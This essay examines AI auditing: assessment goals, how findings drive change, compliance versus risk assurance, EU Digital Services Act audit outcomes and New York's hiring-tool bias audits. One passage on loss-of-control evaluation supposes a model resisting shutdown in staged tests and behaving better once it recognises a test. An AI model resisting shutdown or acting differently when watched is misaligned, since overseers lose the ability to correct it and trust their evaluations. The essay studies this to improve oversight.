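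The compliance audit does well under "evaluate" and badly under "inform" because it checks only a fixed set of criteria. An auditor who checks the hiring tool only against limits for sex and race can give a clear answer, but she may never notice if the tool marks down applicants who took a year off work through illness. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk about the CDT framework, Bogen criticises New York's law on these grounds, saying its audits are excellent for comparing organisations but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

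Red teaming has the opposite weakness. If five testers spend a week trying to trick the hiring tool and fail, the tool may be robust, or the testers may have lacked skill or time. The vendor's customers cannot tell which. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that its evaluations are not comprehensive safety assessments, as the forum essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* points out.

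A compliance audit also deserves its "strong" rating only where good criteria exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that they don't yet exist for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Companies rarely make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore considers talk of "auditing" premature and argues that companies should first publish their evidence so that others can develop standards from it. In CDT's terms, the field still needs to inform and communicate before anyone can evaluate.

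The ratings under "change" depend less on the tool itself than the other ratings do. A bias audit may lead to a product being withdrawn or may go unread, depending on who receives it and what they can do about it.

### Why would a finding change anyone's conduct?

A theory of change describes the steps from an action to the result someone wants. For an audit, it explains why anyone would act differently after reading the report. Bogen observes that people who set goals for AI assessments nearly always assume the work will somehow motivate institutions to reduce the risks it reveals. They disagree about how this would happen, and often don't state their assumption.

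Suppose an examiner finds that the hiring tool invites 40% of qualified men to interview but only 28% of equally qualified women. The gap might close through internal learning, market pressure, publicity or legal sanction.

With internal learning, the vendor's engineers read the result and correct the tool. This is often the quickest route, and the only one that works easily before release. Current practice also relies on it heavily. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68% of the 519 evaluations developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish to describe a model and its tests, were internal. But internal learning depends on managers wanting to know about flaws and paying to repair them. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own tests, and notes that company lawyers may resist written records that an opponent could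 later demand. Internal learning should work best when the flaw also hurts the company. A tool that overlooks good female candidates is a worse product, so this vendor has some reason to fix it.

Market pressure works only if the employer sees the gap and buys from someone else. To do that, the employer needs comparable figures from other vendors and has to care about the difference. In hiring, the harm falls on applicants, who don't choose the tool. An employer who mainly wants to save recruiters' time may accept the gap, particularly if rejected applicants never learn why.

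Publicity requires neither the vendor's consent nor a willing customer. A researcher or journalist names the company, and the company acts to protect its reputation. Gender Shades, the standard success story, had a simple result and well-known targets. A vendor the public has never heard of has less reputation to protect. Reporters may also lose interest before anyone checks the company's fix.

Legal sanction works even on a reluctant company, provided the finding shows a breach of law and an authority will act on it. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, as Birhane and colleagues recount, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut welfare for people with developmental disabilities. The threat of enforcement can also produce paperwork with little substance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading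 developers had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, complains that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

It can be hard to tell whether an audit or something else led a company to change. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and later said it would change its practices, including ending its use of facial analysis. Birhane and colleagues point out that HireVue announced these changes only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Anyone who counts this as a success for auditing would need to explain why the complaint alone was not enough.

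A theory of change should also cover what happens if the examiners find nothing or cannot finish. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that the UK institute could not properly verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that companies have no obligation to listen to such evaluators. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to this whole arrangement because it lets companies carry on until someone else proves that a system is dangerous.

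A rule that forbade releasing a model until it had passed would put the burden on the company and give it a strong reason to help the testers finish. The rule would also need a pass mark that people trusted. If Cotra is right, nobody can yet set one for the loss of human control, although a city could set one for interview rates.

### How often findings have led to change

Two reviews have looked for the consequences of many examinations. Birhane and colleagues covered the earlier of the two periods, reviewing 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022. They also studied selected law firms, consultancies, news organisations, civil society groups and government bodies. They searched audit reports and related news stories for documented effects, which they defined broadly enough that media coverage of a neglected harm could count.

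They describe concrete effects on companies or policy as "fairly uncommon" but do not calculate a success rate, so their study cannot show what percentage of audits work. They found that the impact of academic audits was often unclear. Many of the researchers may not have been aiming for impact, since only 14% of the abstracts of studies that examined a product, model or algorithm used the word "accountability".

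Journalists had the most impressive record. Their investigations helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Regulators could impose penalties directly, as when the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, which are prominent partly because of their successes. An academic paper from 2022 had also had little time to affect anything. Still, in the successful cases the auditors named a specific target and said what they wanted it to do, and this seemed to matter more than whether they worked inside or outside the company.

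The second review does give numbers. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which came out in November 2026, researchers at the Harvard centre collected 449 evaluation reports on the most advanced AI models. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published them between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings and then narrowed them down:

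- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own published frameworks.
- 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed. Only 25 had one.

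A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The researchers also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of serious findings counted as having no response may include some that companies acted on, because a developer that quietly repaired a flaw, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The count can also overstate evaluators' influence, since a company might credit an evaluator for a safeguard it had already planned. Companies also sometimes make costly changes for reasons other than an evaluator's findings. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

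Even on a generous reading, the figures suggest that publishing findings is not enough. If a company fixed a problem without telling anyone, its customers still don't know that they are safer, and other developers cannot learn from the repair. The study provides less evidence about legal sanctions, because governments have barely tried them on these models, with one binding action among 211 findings. The low response rate is therefore not evidence that sanctions would fail. The Belfer Center researchers studied oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport, and recommend borrowing formal procedures that require a company to respond and someone else to check the remedy.

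A client can apply the same idea on a small scale by deciding, before the work starts, what will follow from a bad result. *Audit Cards* (2025) states that audits are effective only if the underlying evaluations are rigorous and feed into decisions. The employer might agree with the vendor that, if women's invitation rate falls more than five percentage points below men's, recruiters will read the résumés by hand until the vendor has corrected the tool and the examiner has retested it. Without such an agreement, the vendor can argue after seeing the results that a gap of 12 points is acceptable.

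### When one exercise has to serve several goals

One objection to CDT's advice is that few clients can afford a separate examination for each goal. A small employer may have the budget for only one. Developers of advanced AI may rarely grant outsiders deep access, so evaluators will want to use it for everything they can. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks these companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. They would study the AI systems, serious incidents, and how the companies train, deploy and oversee their models. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose also combine goals.

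Bogen accepts that several goals may be worth pursuing but says no single exercise can achieve them all. Still, two goals combine well when the same evidence serves both. The Information Commissioner's Office reads documents, runs tests and interviews staff, then uses this material to give an organisation both an assurance rating and recommendations for improvement. Similarly, an examiner who reruns the hiring tool on 2,000 past applications could tell the lawyer whether the gap exceeds a limit and show the engineers which kinds of résumé cause it.

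Learning and punishment are harder to combine. An engineer who knows that the report may go to a prosecutor has good reason to say little. California's SB 1047, which did not become law, would have required auditors to assess whether AI developers complied with its requirements and to identify areas for improvement. The state's attorney general could have demanded the reports. The threat of legal action might have made companies take the findings seriously, but it might also have made their staff less frank. A client that needs candid accounts of near misses may do better to gather them in a separate, protected inquiry, as long as nobody can use the protection to hide a breach of the law.

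Having to reach a verdict can also leave an examiner too little time to explore. When time runs short, the examiner will finish the items the contract requires and drop the open-ended interviews. Clients can guard against this by reserving time for those interviews and asking for their results separately, so that a pass on the checklist doesn't seem to cover harms the examiner only began to explore.

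Another difficulty is that auditors may have to deliver a verdict before anyone has settled the criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of very large online platforms to reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The law also seems to expect the audits to make platforms find and address risks, but Bogen doubts that they will prompt the right repairs while nobody has said concretely how a platform should address a given risk.

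Where time allows, it may work better to look for problems first and verify compliance afterwards. Journalists helped expose discrimination in Facebook's housing advertisements. The US Department of Justice then reached a settlement in 2022 that required Meta, Facebook's owner, to stop using one of its advertising tools for housing. The settlement also set measures for Meta's ad delivery system and required an outside reviewer to verify the company's quarterly reports against them. The journalists could search freely because they didn't have to certify anything. By the time the reviewer started, the department and Meta had already negotiated the measures, which made a firm answer possible.

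## Telling harms that fit a checklist from harms that do not

Many harms have no agreed measures like those in Meta's settlement, and for a few, nobody yet knows how to set them. So once a client has chosen a goal, the next question is whether an examiner can check for the harm against fixed criteria or someone first has to find out what form it takes.

### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

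CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) divides assurance into two types. In compliance assurance, an examiner compares a system with an existing standard. In risk assurance, the examiner asks an open-ended question about how the system works and must judge which risks deserve attention. CDEI classes compliance audit, certification, accreditation and formal verification as compliance assurance, and impact assessment, impact evaluation, bias audit and red teaming as risk assurance.

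An employer could ask whether the hiring tool's vendor deletes applicants' records after 12 months, as its contract requires. That is a compliance question, and two competent examiners should give the same answer. If the employer asks how software that reads résumés will affect job applicants, they may list different effects, and both lists could be useful.

The people who write a standard make many of the judgements in advance about what to examine and how. In an open inquiry the examiner makes them along the way, which CDEI thinks is easier for larger organisations with dedicated compliance staff. CDEI also considers independent third parties essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance, where they mainly bring expertise or a different perspective. Independence seems more important to risk assurance than CDEI suggests. As Bogen notes, the flexibility of open-ended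 methods lets an organisation avoid or play down topics that implicate its own products. A vendor exploring the harms of its own tool has more room to do this than one working through a checklist, so it arguably needs an outsider more.

CDEI warns against confusing compliance methods, such as audits, with impact assessments in two ways. First, people load compliance work onto impact assessments. If an employer's impact assessment form has 60 questions about encryption and record-keeping, staff will spend their time on matters that one auditor could have settled for all the vendor's customers, and may never talk to applicants. Second, people discuss audits "as if they can achieve loftier goals", such as making a hiring tool just. CDEI would use compliance methods for the basic quality and safety problems that recur everywhere, and impact assessments for problems particular to one organisation's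 use of a system.

### From two families to a scale

Many examinations fall between a pure check and a pure inquiry. In its roadmap, CDEI therefore arranged assurance techniques along a spectrum, from impact assessment, for future harms that are uncertain, ambiguous and not yet observable, to formal verification, for properties that people can measure objectively and with high certainty. For example, an engineer might prove that the hiring tool never gives a score outside 0 to 100, whatever résumé it receives.

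If a proof can show that scores stay between 0 and 100, nobody needs a panel of experts to give an opinion on it. But formal verification is useless where the subject is ambiguous or subjective, and CDEI gives fairness as an example. An engineer might prove that changing the name on a résumé never changes its score, but the tool could still mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and people would still disagree about whether it was fair.

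Bogen divides the same ground by how narrow the examiner's question is:

- An exploratory inquiry looks for harms without being limited to a list. OpenAI told the red teamers who tested its GPT-4o model to look for novel risks as well as to test known ones.
- A structured inquiry works through a list of harms that somebody has already drawn up. At the hacker conference DEFCON, organisers of a public red-teaming exercise gave testers 21 categories to work on.
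- A focused inquiry takes one known harm and studies it by several methods. An examiner might ask why the hiring tool invites fewer women, and look at its training data, at who applies and at how recruiters use the scores.
- A specific inquiry applies one metric or requirement. The examiner compares the hiring tool's impact ratio for women with a threshold.

Inquiries often narrow in this order as people learn more about a harm, and Bogen warns against moving to the last step too early. The middle steps make the scale better than CDEI's two families. A structured inquiry has fixed topics but no fixed answers, so it can look like a compliance check but require almost as much judgement as an open search.

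### Five questions about a harm

CDEI's and Bogen's reasons for preferring one method over another suggest five questions for deciding whether a particular harm fits a checklist, though neither offers a quick test.

1. Is the harm known? Somebody should be able to describe it before the examination starts.
2. Is it measurable? Different examiners who follow the same procedure should get roughly the same result.
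3. Is it observable in time? It should show up while someone can still correct or withdraw the system.
4. Is it attributable to the system? The examiner needs a way to separate the system's effect from other causes.
5. Is there an agreed limit? A law, a contract or a regulator should say how much is too much.

If all five answers are yes, the harm is bounded and a compliance audit is enough. Unlike the first four questions, which call for knowledge, the fifth calls for a decision. A legislature or two contracting parties can set a limit quickly, but if nobody can measure the harm, the limit will have to apply to something else.

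| | Unequal invitation rates in hiring | Leaked personal data | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Loss of control of an advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known? | Yes | Yes | Partly: it has a name but no settled definition | Partly: people can name the danger but not the form it would take |
| Measurable? | Yes, for groups on record | Mostly | Poorly: hours of use are a weak substitute | Only through behaviour in staged tests |
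| Observable in time? | Yes, within one hiring round | Yes in tests, though real leaks can go unnoticed | Slowly, over months | Perhaps not |
| Attributable? | Yes, by rerunning the tool | Yes, with planted records | With difficulty | In a test, yes; after an accident, perhaps |
| Agreed limit? | In some places | A contract can set one | No | No |

Unequal invitation rates fit a checklist most easily, because an examiner can rerun the tool on last month's applications and compare the impact ratio with whatever limit applies. But this check works only for groups that the employer has on record. If the employer didn't ask applicants about disability, the examiner can't calculate the ratio for disabled people.

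Leaked data is nearly as easy to measure. Testers could add 1,000 invented applicants to the records used to train the tool and then try to extract their telephone numbers. If they extract three, the leak rate for that attack is 0.3%, and the numbers must have come from those records, because the applicants do not exist. The contract might set the limit at zero. But the tool could also invade privacy without leaking data. It might infer from a gap in a résumé that an applicant had been pregnant, and a count of leaked telephone numbers would not capture this.

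Emotional dependence fits a checklist much less well, even though companies now recognise it as a risk. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that Google had added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to the risks it assesses. But usage time alone does not show dependence, because a person who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may be practising Spanish. Lonely people may also seek out chatbots, so a finding that heavy users are lonelier does not show that the chatbot made them so. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but it would have to follow people for months, and by then the company might have replaced the model. People also disagree about how much reliance is bad, especially for someone who has few other people to talk to.

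Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Testers can stage a situation, order a model 1,000 times to shut down, and report that it resisted four times. But nobody knows how well that result predicts what the model would do outside the test, or whether the model behaved better because it recognised the test. Examiners of hiring tools can learn from the first people harmed, but the first unmistakable case of lost control might come too late for anyone to learn from it. Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe would be unacceptable, but they do not agree on how large a chance of one is acceptable, or on how to estimate that chance.

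None of this ranks the harms by seriousness. A biased hiring tool can damage thousands of careers while passing all five questions.

### Why the wrong tool misleads or wastes money

Suppose a chatbot company hires an auditor to confirm that it "protects users from emotional dependence". The auditor needs criteria, but none exist for dependence, so somebody has to choose something checkable instead. That is likely to be the company, which knows the product best. It proposes that the chatbot remind users to take a break after an hour. The auditor samples 10,000 long conversations, finds the reminder in 9,990 of them and reports that the company meets the criterion.

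The report is accurate, but a parent who reads the headline will probably conclude that the chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager, even though nobody has examined any users for dependence. The company now has a reason to perfect its reminder, since next year's auditor will count it again. Any employee who still worries about dependence has to argue against a clean audit. In that respect the audit may be worse than no audit, because it makes the question of dependence look settled when nobody has answered it.

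The opposite mistake is to use an open-ended assessment for a harm that fits a checklist. This costs money and makes rules hard to enforce. Imagine that a city wants to stop hiring tools from favouring men and asks each employer to assess "gender impacts". Two hundred employers who use the same tool each pay for interviews and workshops, when most of them could have learned the main fact from a short calculation. One assessor calls the gap in invitation rates moderate and another calls the same gap understandable, so a rejected applicant cannot compare the two reports. The city cannot easily fine anyone, because employers only had to consider gender impacts, and they all did. Bogen adds that open-ended work can draw resources away from harms already identified, and that an organisation may use an incomplete assessment to justify going ahead.

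A client who can't decide whether a harm is bounded should treat it as open-ended until someone shows otherwise. This may waste money on a broader assessment than the harm needs, but the client can see that waste in invoices and thick reports. Using a checklist for an open-ended harm can produce a misleading pass, which looks the same as a deserved one.

### What auditors did under the Digital Services Act

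The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is close to an experiment on this distinction. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance with a long list of duties.

Some of the duties are fixed, such as providing a contact point for the authorities (Article 11(1)) and keeping the documents behind a risk assessment (Article 34(3)). The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are more open. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), Article 34(1) requires companies to identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks that arise from how their services are designed, work and are used, including risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health. Article 35(1) then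 requires companies to reduce those risks. Neither article specifies how to measure damage to civic discourse or how much is too much.

If the distinction between bounded and open-ended harms matters in practice, we would expect auditors to give clear passes and failures on the fixed duties and to hedge on systemic risk. The rules for these audits give them an easy way to hedge, the opinion "positive with comments". In the text reproduced by Eurlexa, this means that the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.

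KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) tallied the opinions in 23 audits from the second yearly cycle. The counts in this table are calculated from KPMG's percentages. Totals differ slightly between duties.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11(1): have a contact point for authorities | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
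| 34(3): keep the risk assessment's supporting documents | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 16(5): promptly tell people who report content what the company decided and how to challenge it | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 34(1): identify and assess systemic risks | 7 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 34(2): consider how recommender systems, advertising and other factors affect those risks | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 35(1): reduce the risks | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

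The auditors hedged more often on systemic risks than on DSA duties overall. They gave "positive with comments" in 10 of 18 opinions (56%) on identifying systemic risks and 10 of 19 (53%) on reducing them, compared with 15% of opinions across all duties. Yet they failed only one company in 18 on identifying risks, the same 6% as for DSA duties in general. On Article 16(5), the duty with the most failures, they failed more than half of the companies on which they reached a conclusion.

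The clearest comparison is within Article 34, where auditors found it easy to say whether a company had kept the documents behind its risk assessment but hard to say whether the assessment was any good. Both duties were equally new, so the novelty of the law doesn't explain the difference. KPMG audits some of these platforms, but that doesn't explain it either, because anyone can check its tally against the published reports. KPMG attributes the many comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of Articles 34 and 35.

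The missing conclusions were as common for Article 16(5) as for Article 34(1), so open-endedness cannot be the main cause. Many were missing because auditors declined to judge duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the law gives auditors no such exemption, and that an audit would be most useful for these duties.

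Even the positive opinions on systemic risk mean less than they seem to. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first cycle and found that auditors had largely confined themselves to procedure, checking whether a company had documented a process and linked each risk to a safeguard. The DSA also requires a fresh risk assessment before a company launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none of the three said that a particular launch should have triggered an assessment, which would have required deciding what "critical" means.

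Professional auditors made the same substitution as in the chatbot example when they audited platforms under the DSA. Holznagel reports that EY's audit of Facebook used the text of the DSA as its criteria, adding Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Their contract stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY's report on YouTube likewise gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, although a large part of people's worries about YouTube concerns its recommender systems.

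Holznagel blames the auditors' caution more than the law. He argues that where the DSA is vague, auditors should say what they think it requires, and that their disagreements would help everyone work out an answer. The first audit cycle partly supports his view. The consultancy FTI, which audited X, was bolder than its competitors and gave the only negative opinions on systemic-risk duties. But those opinions rested mostly on procedural gaps that a checklist would have caught. For example, X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems affected risks, and it failed to produce an assessment that it claimed to have.

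X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the next cycle. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. An open-ended duty makes switching auditors more attractive, because a company can always describe an unwelcome opinion as one of several possible interpretations of the duty.

Caution also weakened audits of duties that look fixed. Large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users. Facebook offered one, but campaigners say users' choice of it did not last. EY reported no problem, but it never asked whether the law requires the choice to last. So an audit can miss a harm that passes the first four questions because nobody has defined the limit.

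The Commission has been more willing than the auditors to judge substance. In July 2026 it fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, a few months after fining its competitor Temu €200 million for similar breaches (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). An authority can therefore enforce open-ended duties if it has the staff and the will to investigate. However, both cases concerned illegal goods, which are among the easier systemic risks to establish. An inspector can buy a toy and test whether it is unsafe, but cannot test for damage to civic discourse in the same way.

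### The line moves

CDEI classed bias audits as open-ended risk assurance in 2021, but New York's hiring-tool law has since reduced one kind of bias audit to calculating a ratio. The distinction therefore largely reflects how much work people have done on a harm, rather than anything deeper, so any answer to the five questions needs a date. The distinction is still useful to someone who has to order an examination this year, because the choice depends on whether that work has already been done.

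A question that looked like a calculation can also become a matter of judgement again. Bogen describes a fair-lending review of the American lender Upstart in which both sides accepted the need to look for a less discriminatory lending model that was equally accurate. They reached an impasse over how to allow for statistical uncertainty when comparing models.

Another objection is that two categories are too few, because standards can guide judgement without replacing it. CDEI concedes that the EU's data protection law gave organisations a common language for assessing privacy risks without providing clear pass marks, and suspects that fairness may end up in a similar position. Similar guidance is now emerging under the DSA. Article 28(1) requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors, and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what that might mean. Compact's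 *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that companies may use them as benchmarks and justify any departure. One guideline is that asking users to state their own age is no longer enough.

Most companies' 2026 reports compare their practices with these guidelines, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant. FTI had reached the same verdict a year earlier, so the guidelines cannot be the only reason for it. Some reports from this third cycle had not been published by the start of December 2026, and it is too early to tell whether auditors in general have become firmer.

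Outsiders can set such benchmarks too. Liberties and EPD, two European campaign organisations, derived four from Articles 34 and 35 and applied them to several platforms' reports. One is whether a company treats a risk as a product of its own design or only as misuse by other people. Two readers might still disagree about a given report, but they would be judging it on the same question. Such lists work best when they stay open to additions. Bogen warns that organisations can cite an established list of harms to justify not looking further.

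The most serious worry is that people who like the five questions will try to turn every no into a yes as fast as possible. A metric adopted early can hide the harm it is meant to measure. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the European Board's first report, objects that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, although the law also includes foreseeable ones. Such a report leaves out harms that are slow to appear, for which an open inquiry is most useful.

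A metric adopted too early can mislead even when the harm is countable, as illegal goods are. The European Commission found that AliExpress had underestimated the amount of illegal goods on its site because its assessment relied on a single figure, which reflected only part of its moderation work (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*, on the German site ComputerBase). An auditor who checked only whether that figure was correct could have passed the assessment.

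## Auditing against fixed criteria

For a bounded harm, a compliance audit can determine whether a system stays within the agreed limit. The steps, in order, are to define the system, set the criteria, obtain data, run the test, draw a conclusion, report it and correct any failures. The criteria have to come before the test because someone who has already seen the results can choose a limit to fit them.

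### From definition to remedy

Suppose the employer commissions a compliance audit of its hiring tool. The employer and the auditor first agree that the audit will cover version 3, set to this employer's cut-off score, as it screened warehouse applicants from January to June. They specify the cut-off because the same software can treat men and women alike at one cut-off and very differently at another.

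They then write down the criterion. The tool will fail if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. A limit on this ratio differs from a limit on the gap between the rates. If a tool selects 4% of men and 2% of women, the gap is only two percentage points, but the tool selects women at half the rate of men. The parties also have to settle details that can decide a close case, such as whether someone who applied twice counts once, what to do about applicants who left the question about sex blank, and how to treat a gap that chance could explain.

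Next, the auditor obtains the data, ideally by exporting the records herself rather than accepting a spreadsheet from the vendor. She can compare the number of applications with another source, such as the employer's confirmation emails. To test the tool, she recalculates the selection rates and reruns version 3 on a sample of stored applications to confirm that the recorded scores came from that version.

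She then concludes only whether the tool met the criterion. Her report should give the criterion, the period, the source of the data and the number of applicants she had to leave out, because readers need these to judge how much weight to give a pass. If the tool fails, the remedy agreed in the contract takes effect. The auditor retests the corrected version on new applications, because the vendor could have tuned it to the old ones. She should leave the repair to the vendor's engineers so that she doesn't audit her own work.

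### A bias audit in numbers

Between January and June, 400 men and 200 women applied. The tool selected 120 of the men, or 30%, and 45 of the women, or 22.5%. The impact ratio for women is 22.5 divided by 30, which is 0.75.

The 80% limit is the American four-fifths rule. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact". But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many federal laws against workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Whether the ratio is above or below 0.8, it does not by itself establish whether unlawful discrimination occurred.

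By the four-fifths rule, the tool fails. But if it had selected 48 women instead of 45, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the tool would have passed, so it is worth asking how much of the result is luck. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough answer. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/45 − 1/200 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.152

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.298, and e^0.298 is about 1.35. Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by 1.35 gives an interval of about 0.56 to 1.01. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that selects women at little more than half the rate for men, or one that selects both at the same rate.

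How this uncertainty affects the verdict depends on the wording of the criterion. If the contract requires a ratio of at least 0.8 among the people who actually applied, the tool failed, because their ratio was 0.75. If the criterion concerns how the tool treats applicants of this kind in general, the audit is inconclusive, and the parties should have agreed beforehand whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. A rule that fails the tool only when the whole interval lies below 0.8 favours the vendor, and small employers will rarely have enough applicants for any tool to fail. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 0.8 for a pass favours applicants, but may fail a fair tool because there is too little data.

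Collecting more data narrows the interval slowly. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, it would shrink to about 0.68 to 0.82, which excludes equal treatment but still includes the limit of 0.8. Bringing the whole interval below the limit would take nearly 13,000 applicants.

The interval also allows only for chance, not for missing records. Suppose another 30 applicants had not stated their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate bounds for such cases by assigning all the people with missing data to one group. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would fall to 0.65. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.09. Neither extreme is likely, but 30 blank answers out of 630 are enough to put the verdict in doubt.

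Even an exact ratio doesn't show whether a tool is useful, since one that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1. The ratio doesn't account for qualifications, so a gap may partly reflect who applied, and an even result may hide the rejection of better-qualified women. It also excludes women who saw the advertisement but never applied.

When a tool gives scores, the audit result depends on the cutoff the auditor chooses. Suppose twice as many men as women apply, and 51% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.94, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the 60 highest scorers, and 50 of them are men, the same ratio for interview rates is 0.4.

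### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that score candidates, these ratios compare the share of each group scoring above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

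The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The work is therefore an evaluation rather than a compliance audit, despite early news coverage suggesting that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

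For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in autumn 2023. They searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight may decide that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, falls outside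 it or doesn't use such a tool.

In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But *Null Compliance* reports that, in the experience of auditors interviewed for a companion study, many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial motive to withhold poor results. The researchers calculated that the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case worth more than that. The auditors' recollections would be weak evidence on their own, but they could help explain why so few of the published ratios were low.

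Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The contrast with the earlier study is smaller than it looks, because an audit can contain many ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

More worryingly, Gerchick and colleagues found that some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits. Where auditors disclosed how many applicants this affected, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption described above, and 28% if those applicants resembled the rest. Some auditors had used test data instead of real applications. In some cases they had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which makes scores roughly even between groups however the real tool behaves.

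Enforcement did little to correct any of this. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and called enforcement "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025 (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches where the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The 17 breaches weren't proven, but a gap that wide suggests the department was missing many violations.

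In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under a new commissioner with more money and staff. The forecast covers the department's work in general, so it does not show that hiring tools will be a priority.

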